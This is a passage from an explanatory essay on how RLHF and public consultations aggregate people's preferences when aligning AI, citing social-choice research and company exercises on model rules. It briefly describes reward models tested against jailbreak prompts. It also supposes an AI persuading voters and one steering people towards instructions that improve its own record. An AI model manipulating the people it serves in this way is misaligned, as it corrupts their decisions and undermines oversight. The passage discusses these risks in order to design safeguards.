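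Their compromise relies on medians. If the company builds at the median location, 3 kilometres, the last customer can't pull the building towards himself by claiming to live at 40 or 4,000. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each annotator cares about each feature of an answer, take the median for each feature, and allow for errors in the estimates. Under some assumptions about what the AI can do, an annotator can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain halves when every annotator answers four times as many questions.

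In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion. Suppose annotators say only which of two answers they prefer, and the AI gives each answer as often as they chose it. An annotator who prefers the first answer can't gain by voting for the second, and has no way to exaggerate. They prove that ordinary RLHF behaves like this on average if annotators are perfectly consistent, the questions in training match those in use, and a simple formula describes everyone's preferences.

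The two papers don't contradict each other, because exaggeration helps a voter only when the training method measures how strongly people feel. Lying may also help when an AI must pick a single best answer from three or more. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under ideal conditions, the scoring model used in RLHF ranks answers as the Borda count would. The 55 voters showed how to exploit the Borda count.

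Ignoring how strongly people feel makes some outcomes worse. If 99 annotators slightly prefer an answer with a joke about an illness and one annotator has the illness, the AI tells the joke 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss in such cases has no upper limit in theory, but it was limited in the four sets of real judgements they examined, which included the food-rescue comparisons.

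Developers could instead pay people to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check them. Such schemes may suit crowd workers, who work for money, but hardly any payment would outweigh a voter's interest in what a superintelligence does.

### Safeguards

Rules that limit what one voter can gain by lying are worth having, but organisers should test them against determined liars. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes auctions where engineers train the rules to keep the gains from lying small. A computer then checks the rules by searching for profitable lies, and a weak search makes the rules look safer than they are. Such limits usually apply to one person at a time, so a group that coordinates may still gain. They also don't prevent persuasion,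 because a misled voter who fills in the ballot honestly hasn't broken any rule.

Choosing participants by lot stops a determined minority from packing the vote, as the users who corrupted Tay did. If 45% of the public favours an option, a random assembly of 1,000 people has less than a one in a thousand chance of containing a majority for it. Nobody can bribe or threaten the members before the draw, because nobody knows who they will be. After the draw, though, a manipulator has to reach only 1,000 people instead of billions. One person would need about 233 hours to spend fourteen minutes with each member, but an AI could hold all the conversations at once. The organisers should therefore make the draw late, keep the names secret and control who can contact the members.

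The AI that informs voters should also be separate from the AI that carries out their decision. An AI that does both could improve its record by steering people towards instructions that are easy to follow, as it did with the flats. Separation removes that incentive, but two AIs from the same company, or trained on similar data, may share the same biases. The organisers could check for this by randomly assigning voters to advisers built by different companies. If one group ends up ten points more favourable to a proposal than another, at least one adviser is probably biasing the vote. The organisers could also limit the advisers to short, slow replies, which removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Under those limits, participants felt they had learned less, and the AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater.

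Counting the views that people held on a fixed date protects against the worst manipulations. If someone kills 11 of A's supporters after that date, A still wins by 55 to 45. Closing the electoral roll isn't enough, because the murdered supporters couldn't vote. The AI also gains nothing by talking people out of wanting houses, since the 60 who wanted one on that date still count. The date has to fall before anyone has a reason to manipulate the record, and no date that organisers could choose now would include the views of people killed in earlier genocides.

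An old record also ignores everyone who has since changed their mind for good reasons. When votes recur, the record may be more useful for detecting possible manipulation than for settling the decision. If a new vote differs sharply from the record, the organisers could investigate and ask people again some months later. Most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation should have faded by then, as long as the AI hasn't kept talking to voters about the question. The effects of killing and forced re-education would not fade, so in those cases the AI should go back to the older record.

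## How preference training already combines people's views

The link between RLHF and the Borda count, mentioned in the previous section, holds even if the developers weren't thinking about voting. Annotators' comparisons act as ballots, and the possible answers to a question act as candidates.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers start with a language model that can already write fluently and then take three steps:

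1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and an annotator picks the better one. Many annotators do this for many questions.
2. The developers fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score.
3. They adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. In this formula, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

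P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The developers look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

This works well when one answer is better and annotators sometimes fail to notice. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, it treats all disagreement as error, even when people disagree because their values differ.

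### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose the 100 people who ranked three draft constitutions earlier now rank three answers to a question, also called A, B and C. As before, 55 people rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, B's fitted score is about 0.53 higher than A's, and A's is about 0.99 higher than C's. Training therefore favours B, although 55% of people prefer A to B.

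| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The scores get all three comparisons wrong, but each answer's two percentages add up to the same total in both columns: 110 for A, 145 for B and 45 for C. These are the answers' Borda totals.

The best fit must predict the right total number of wins for every answer, because if it predicted too few for one answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the highest Borda total also gets the highest score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the same equation in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF with annotators who disagree. Its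 theorem assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair is equally likely to come up, and that each answer's score can vary independently of the others.

Decisions that seem technical can change which option wins. If annotators never see C, A scores 0.20 more than B. A also wins if the developers replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores, which Halpern and colleagues report is common. A developer who does this to clean up the data has in effect switched to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none.

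Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In theory it favours the same answers as training with one. According to Stanford's textbook chapter, the link to the Borda count can fail in practice, for example when annotators see some kinds of answer more often than others, or when different groups judge different pairs.

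The third step of RLHF determines how strongly the model favours the highest-scoring answer. In theory, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(k × score), where k is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is smaller. If the model was originally equally likely to give each of the three answers, with k = 1 it gives B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. With k = 5 it gives B 93% of the time and A 7%, although the annotators' judgements are the same.

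This also explains how RLHF can resemble both the Borda count and the random annotator of the previous section. If we drew random pairs of the three answers and used the fitted probabilities to pick each winner, B would win 145 times out of 300 on average. It would win equally often if one of the 100 people, chosen at random, picked each winner. So far, everybody has an equal influence on the result. Pushing the model hard towards the highest score then makes it give answer B almost every time.

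### What comparisons leave out

A comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to university. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families pay for their studies. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

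Suppose 80 of 100 users are rich and 20 are poor, and we can score how well things turn out for each of them.

| | Each rich student | Each poor student | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot leaves out the grant | 90 | 30 | 78 |
| Chatbot mentions the grant | 89 | 80 | 87 |

Mentioning the grant is much better on average but loses by 80 votes to 20. The students' income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context", information that affects people's judgements but is not given to the reward model.

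Pooling everyone's comparisons provably ranks answers by their average value if the disagreement is like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. When disagreement follows a pattern, as it does with income, no method can always recover that order from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They also tested reward models built on language models, using data from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The test used "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these scores, but the test shows that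 pooling can cause problems even when annotators disagree because of their instructions rather than their values.

### How much average welfare training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this loss can get. They assume that each person values each answer between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times the difference in value in place of the difference in scores. A larger β means that people more reliably choose the answer they value more. The "distortion" of a training method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case.

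For example, let β be 5. Suppose that 20 of 100 people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80 value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The 20 choose A over any other answer 99% of the time. The 80 have only a weak preference, so they still choose A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses, and no method can tell which answer is A. With hundreds of answers to choose from, training will almost certainly settle on one of the others, which have an average value of 0.08, compared with 0.20 for A.

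In general, if each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. RLHF without the penalty for drifting does worse than this, but its distortion is at most D². When β is 5, that puts it between 2.5 and 6.4.

The penalty can make RLHF far worse. Suppose that β is 10 and there are 10,000 people. All but two of them value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The other two value only B. C is the best answer, but the original model almost never gives it. The penalty prevents training from changing that, so training can only shift the model between A and B. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons are against C, which wins almost every time. B beats C about 245 times in a million, mostly because of its two supporters, while A beats C about 223 times in a million. B therefore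 gets a higher score than A, and training favours B, although people value A about 500 times as much on average.

Gölz and colleagues prove that in examples of this kind the distortion grows exponentially with β. If the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

These theorems concern worst cases, and the second example is contrived, since annotators hardly ever compare A with B directly. The example works only because the mix of answers the annotators judge is very different from the mix the model gives. Developers therefore have some reason to collect comparisons between answers the model is likely to produce, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match.

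The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. It ranks models by fitting the same formula to everyone's votes, so the top-ranked model may not serve the average user best.

### Near-duplicate answers

RLHF also inherits the Borda count's vulnerability to clones. This matters more for chatbots than for most elections, because a language model tends to write the same answer many times in slightly different words.

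Suppose that 60% of people prefer B to A, 85% prefer A to C, and 60% prefer B to C. A wins 62.5% of its comparisons on average and B wins 60%, so A gets the highest score. If we add a paraphrase of B that people like exactly as much as B, A's average falls to 55% and B's to 57%, so B overtakes A.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method has this fault and propose a remedy. They weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. B and its paraphrase then split the weight that B had alone, and A stays ahead. They prove that with these weights, adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the scores, as long as people value similar answers similarly.

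A small experiment, using language models as stand-ins for annotators and answers to a single prompt, found that clones affected the standard method much more than the weighted one. The weighted method also requires its designers to choose a measure of how similar two answers are. A poor measure might treat two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" as near-duplicates.

### When training overrules everyone

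The Borda count never ranks one option above another that every voter prefers. Real reward models can, because they calculate scores from an answer's features rather than giving each answer its own independent score. They do this because they have to score answers that no annotator has seen.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest kind of reward model, a weighted sum of features like the one in the food-rescue models. They set two requirements. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model can express that ranking, training should produce it. They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula can violate both requirements, as can a broad family of similar methods.

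This can happen with just one annotator. In an example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), the annotator cares ten times as much about accuracy as about length.

| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

Suppose a single annotator prefers X to Z and Z to Y, and the reward model's total weight is limited. X is much longer than the other two and appears in two of the three comparisons, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on length. Y is slightly longer than Z, so it gets a higher score, even though the annotator prefers Z. With several annotators, nobody has to impose a limit on the weights, because large weights would fit badly wherever the annotators disagree.

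Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist with more flexible reward models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. Training with simple weighted scores satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and all the differences are the same size, although it can still go against a consistent majority. Real data won't meet these conditions, but the result suggests that developers could reduce such failures by choosing comparisons more carefully.

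Failures of unanimity can matter even though thousands of annotators rarely all agree, because the voters can be principles instead of people, as Hollender and Kraiczy propose. If a developer trains a model on comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, there are only three voters, and they will often agree. A failure then means that an answer scores higher than another that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

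Ge and colleagues' alternative is a voting rule called "leximax Copeland subject to PO", where PO stands for Pareto optimality, or unanimity. It fills the ranking one place at a time. For each place, it tries the remaining answers in order, starting with the one that wins the most majority contests, and accepts the first that a weighted score could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Besides meeting both requirements, the rule puts an answer first if a majority rank it first, and moving the winner up someone's ranking never makes it lose. But the rule assumes that a weighted score could reproduce each annotator's own ranking.

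Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, show how restrictive that assumption is. Suppose the only feature is length, and three answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2. A weighted score can rank them from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest, but it can never put the middle one first, even if everybody likes it best. Nasipuri and colleagues add a correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy the requirements. This guarantees a good ranking of the answers in the data, but the right correction is unknown for an answer that no annotator has judged. They therefore designed a second method that improves the weights themselves. On one dataset of human judgements, it produced 16% fewer violations than the ordinary method.

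That is a modest gain in a small test. The theorems prove that failures are possible, but not that they are common. The simplest of these models also leave out the fact that the large networks developers use learn their features during training. An auditor could check for the problem by finding pairs that nearly all annotators ranked the same way and counting how often the reward model ranks them the other way.

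### Nash learning from human feedback

A single score per answer cannot represent a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. In the earlier cycle among 100 people, the Borda totals are 105 for A, 110 for B and 85 for C, so RLHF would favour B even though 65 people prefer A to B.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the scores with a game between two versions of the language model. Both answer the same question, and the version whose answer more people would prefer wins. Training aims for a model that no other version would beat more than half the time. Developers can approach this by having the model play against earlier versions of itself. As in RLHF, they usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

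Without that penalty, and with a fixed list of possible answers, the result is a maximal lottery. For the cycle, the trained model would give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. In the 55 to 45 example it would always give A, whereas RLHF favours B.

The objection to settling a permanent constitution by a single draw hardly applies here, because a chatbot may answer similar questions millions of times.

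Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D, the lowest that any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison. This holds regardless of how developers choose the comparisons or how strictly they keep the model close to the original. In the example with 10,000 people, Nash learning would favour A, because most people prefer it to B.

But a method with a good worst-case guarantee can still leave a minority badly off. Like RLHF, Nash learning would leave out the Pell Grant, because 80 of the 100 users prefer not to read about it. Halpern and colleagues note that it also shares a weakness with other clone-resistant rules, because it fully resists only exact copies.

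### Alternatives to one pooled model

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid forcing everyone's views into one score. The table shows what each would do about the Pell Grant.

| Approach | Likely result |
|---|---|
| One pooled model, with RLHF or Nash learning | Leaves out the grant |
| A personalised model for each user | Mentions the grant to students who seem to need it |
| A model that protects the worst-off group | Mentions the grant to everyone |
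| A model that keeps disagreement visible | Marks the grant as a subject on which users differ |

A single user provides too few comparisons to train their own reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers can instead describe each person as a mixture of a few shared reward models, and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. This seems the best solution when an answer affects only the person who asked, although a model personalized this way may tell people only what they already believe. It doesn't help when one decision applies to everyone, such as a policy for allocating donated kidneys or a decision by a superintelligence that governs the planet.

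Developers can also train one model for each group of like-minded people. The chatbot could then show several answers side by side, draft a compromise, or pick a group's model at random each time. If it picked in proportion to the groups' sizes, it would give A, the answer the 55 people prefer, 55% of the time, and B, the answer the other 45 prefer, 45% of the time. Picking at random would suit a request for a poem better than a question about a medicine's dose.

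Protecting the worst-off requires defining what counts as badly off. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's gain or loss relative to an AI that chooses between two answers by tossing a coin, and set a minimum that everyone must reach. This is mathematically the same as maximising a weighted total of everyone's welfare, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

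The researchers estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, and calculated how each would fare under different rules. Both RLHF and maximising total welfare left some people worse off than the coin toss did. A floor on each person's welfare protected them but lowered the average, because a few people had demands that were hard to meet without making others worse off. The researchers calculated these results from real judgements and did not retrain a chatbot.

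The starting point matters here, as it did in bargaining. If the Pell Grant were the only question and nobody could do worse than under a coin toss, the chatbot would have to mention the grant exactly half the time, since any change would hurt either the rich students or the poor ones. With many questions, it could make up for a student's small loss on one with a gain on another. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum can also reward extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people who feel most strongly could be dangerous, and a fanatic who suffers whenever the chatbot mentions another religion might count as the worst-off person.

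Their method, distributional preference learning, keeps disagreement visible by having the reward model give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer or judged it by different standards. When they applied one version to Anthropic's data, the features of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 53% when the two were pooled. The method detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions without any information that there were two.

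Developers can also use the range to make a model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. The harmful answer then scored higher on 13% of jailbreaks, compared with 25% for the ordinary pooled model, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. This is encouraging for safety, where a few strong objections often deserve attention. On political questions, the same caution might lead a chatbot to avoid anything a minority dislikes.

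Personalised and group models need a record of which comparisons came from the same person, which developers lose when they pool the data anonymously. Keeping this record could help even if they want only one model. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is split between two camps with strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions about the form of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what kinds of people there are and how common each is. Developers could then choose openly whether to aim for the highest average result, the best result for the worst-off, or something else. Asking every annotator for at least two comparisons, and recording which ones came from the same person, would make that choice possible with little extra effort.

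## Public input into the rules of present AI models

Annotators shape a model through individual comparisons, but nobody asks them what its rules should be. Developers write the rules in separate documents, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. Since 2023, both companies have asked samples of the public what such documents should contain.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

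Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with constitutional AI, in which an AI compares two answers against a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These comparisons replace some of the human annotators' comparisons used in RLHF, so changing the principles changes what the model learns. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that promotes public input into technology, let members of the public write the principles for an experimental model.

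For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because they relied on a survey company's demographic data. They also turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with anyone, since pilot studies without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it denied standing to people whom AI will also affect.

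Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything.

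### Consensus between groups

The researchers used "group-aware consensus" to choose among the 275 statements, because under a plain majority one large group could have written the whole constitution. Polis places people on a map so that those who voted alike are close together, and then divides the map into groups, in this case two. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees. If there were more groups, their shares would be multiplied in as well.

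Suppose 80 of 100 people belong to the first group and 20 to the second:

| Statement | First group agreeing | Second group agreeing | Everyone agreeing | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 40% | 88% | 0.40 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

X has more supporters, but Y scores much higher. The score is the product of the two groups' shares of support, so a low share in either group lowers it, as a small gain for one party does in Nash's bargaining formula. The smaller group has as much influence as the larger one, so each of its members has more. One changed vote moves the smaller group's share by 5 percentage points, compared with only 1.25 in the larger group.

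This protects groups that vote differently from everyone else on many statements, but not every minority. Suppose 5% of the people in each group are deaf, and all of them object to a statement that everybody else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

The researchers accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, to keep the training comparable. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true reference point for this choice. They also merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea wouldn't count for more just because several people had proposed it. Anthropic's constitution was less strict about repetition and used the word "harmless" six times.

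The participants agreed about most things. For the median statement, the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points. The choice of rule therefore mattered mainly for divisive statements, which group-aware consensus tends to leave out. Leaving them out looks fair, but a chatbot still has to respond when a user raises a divisive subject. If the constitution doesn't cover the subject, the response depends on the rest of the training, in which the public had no part.

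### What the public's rules changed

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to disabled people. It also tended to ask for good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of mathematics and language, and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

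Using a representative sample of voters didn't make the public model's opinions more representative. Its answers to survey questions about politics matched those of Americans 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model's did, in every political group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. That may be what the participants wanted, since they had asked for impartiality. Both models remained closer to liberals than to conservatives.

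There was no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution, so these differences are only indirect evidence that the public's rules worked. Anthropic did add one principle from the experiment, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution of Claude 3, which it released in March 2024.

### Surveys about OpenAI's rules

In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in what its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* calls "innovative democratic processes to govern AI behavior". One sample question was how far an assistant like ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes. OpenAI later ran its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which led to some of the changes announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), although the sample was not yet broadly representative.

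A larger exercise followed that August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English, but could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 chatbot requests, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree.

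OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate support for the Spec itself. OpenAI points out that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the document. The disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where a public decision would matter most.

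The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and wrote proposals, which an AI then checked against those reasons. The researcher could notice subtler points, such as that participants wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method would be too slow for a much larger survey. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt, without asking the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

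*Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarizes the main results. OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political material for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants also wanted the models to tailor political material to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused, citing the risk of political targeting on a huge scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it intended to allow this, but postponed it until it had better safeguards.

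In January 2026, OpenAI published the reasons behind the participants' rankings in a more usable form. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. The participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own.

The scoring rule gives some people far more influence than others. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people all give a criterion 10, its weight is 10 × 2 = 20. If one person writes her own criterion, which nobody else can rate, and gives it 10, its weight is 10. She has eight times as much influence over the score as each of the 16.

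A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per request. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Some criteria in the full version require a clear moral objection, while others require a neutral, non-judgemental tone. The short version contains neither. Under its criteria, the chatbot should warn him about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements aimed at men. That would probably be a good answer, but a developer who saw only the short list wouldn't know that people had disagreed about whether the chatbot should object on moral grounds.

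In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of comparisons. Hitzig and colleagues also combined everyone's rankings by averaging each answer's position, which gives the same order as the Borda count. The scores agreed with this combined order on about 75% of pairs, so they predict the group's ranking better than an individual's. OpenAI presents the criteria as the participants' views, not its own, and has not promised to train models on them.

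Meta has used discussion more than the other two companies. In 2023, it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a "community forum" about chatbots, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. This was one of Fishkin's deliberative polls, so participants discussed the issue before giving their final answers. People who have heard the arguments are better placed to judge a general rule than people who rank single answers on their own, but in an opinion poll somebody other than the participants still has to write the rule.

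### Letting a language model write the statements

In all these exercises, somebody had to turn thousands of opinions into a few sentences. *Generative Social Choice* proposes having a language model do this instead, with a voting rule to check that the result represents everyone fairly. The aim is proportionality, meaning that each group's influence matches its share of the people.

Suppose 100 people have described their views on a subject, and the organisers want five statements to represent them. Each statement should then speak for 20 people. The method works in rounds:

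1. The language model looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. More exactly, it tries to maximise the 20th-highest rating among everyone who doesn't yet have a statement.
2. The 20 people who rate this statement highest get it as their representative and leave the pool.
3. The process repeats with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

This gives a guarantee called balanced justified representation. If at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at 8 or more out of 10, then at least one of them ends up with a statement they rate at 8 or more.

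The proof starts with the first round in which any of these people gets a statement. All of them were still in the pool when that round began, so the model could have chosen the statement they all rate at 8 or more. Whichever statement it chose must then have a 20th-highest rating of at least 8, so everyone who received it, including at least one of the group, rates it at 8 or more. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just those on a list.

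However, the proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. The researchers tested a real model on abortion policy, where a single consensus statement would probably be useless. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents and used the method to produce five statements. They then recruited another 100 people, assigned 20 to each statement, and asked how well the statement captured their view. Of this second group, 84 said "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose an answer below "well", the middle of the scale.

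That is an impressive result from a small trial, but five statements about abortion don't determine which one a chatbot should follow. They would be most useful for showing a user the range of opinion or giving members of an assembly a fair starting point.

The Habermas Machine is a system for finding one statement that a whole group can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts possible group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and resists clones, then combines the predicted rankings. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system writes and ranks new drafts that take their criticisms into account.

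The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, so the machine was only slightly better than the mediators. Its main advantage is that thousands of groups could use it at once. Groups were also less divided after the process than before it. But the questions concerned British politics, and the groups made no decisions. A participant might like a statement as a summary of the discussion and still object if a company turned it into a rule.

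### Who has the last word

The Democracy Levels framework, which the researcher Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed in 2024, grades organisations by how much power they give to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the organisation decides alone. Above that, it consults the public but can ignore the answer. Higher still, it must follow the public's decisions, and at levels beyond that the public also chooses which questions to decide.

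| Exercise | What the public supplied | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Statements and votes | For the experimental model, the voters, within rules the researchers set. For products, Anthropic |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | Opinions after discussion | Meta |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | Rankings of answers, with reasons | OpenAI's internal review |
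| CoVal, 2026 | Criteria for good answers | Nobody, since there was no rule to decide |

Collective Constitutional AI came closest to a binding vote, but only because the model was an experiment. For the models that people use, every exercise in the table was at most a consultation.

The public still has little say in the two companies' current documents. Anthropic wrote in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a brief on the 2023 project, that AI models' values were set mainly by a small number of developers, with "little opportunity for the public to weigh in". In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude. Its own staff wrote the document and asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, but announced no public exercise like the one in 2023. The new constitution explains at length how Claude should think and why, instead of listing principles, so it would be harder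 to write by vote. The researchers in 2023 could add a popular statement to a list without changing anything else, but a new paragraph in a long explanation may contradict the rest.

OpenAI lets more people take part, but most of them are its employees. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback, including through its efforts to gather "democratic inputs". It also reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. However, people who chose to work for the same company may agree more easily than the public would.

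In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. OpenAI promised to keep learning from feedback, but the announcement mentions no public vote or survey on the five values.

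*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the Spec's rules for action with the Claude constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed a section telling its models to love humanity, which the company seems to have regarded as a matter of style. Under either approach, the company chooses the values, and the public had no way to express a preference between rules and character.

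Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against letting a model judge for itself what people "really" want or how a future society ought to live. The model may help a user reconsider before he sends an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. This rules out governing by coherent extrapolated volition, at least for OpenAI's present models, but it doesn't settle who should decide the rules when users disagree.

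### Consultation without power

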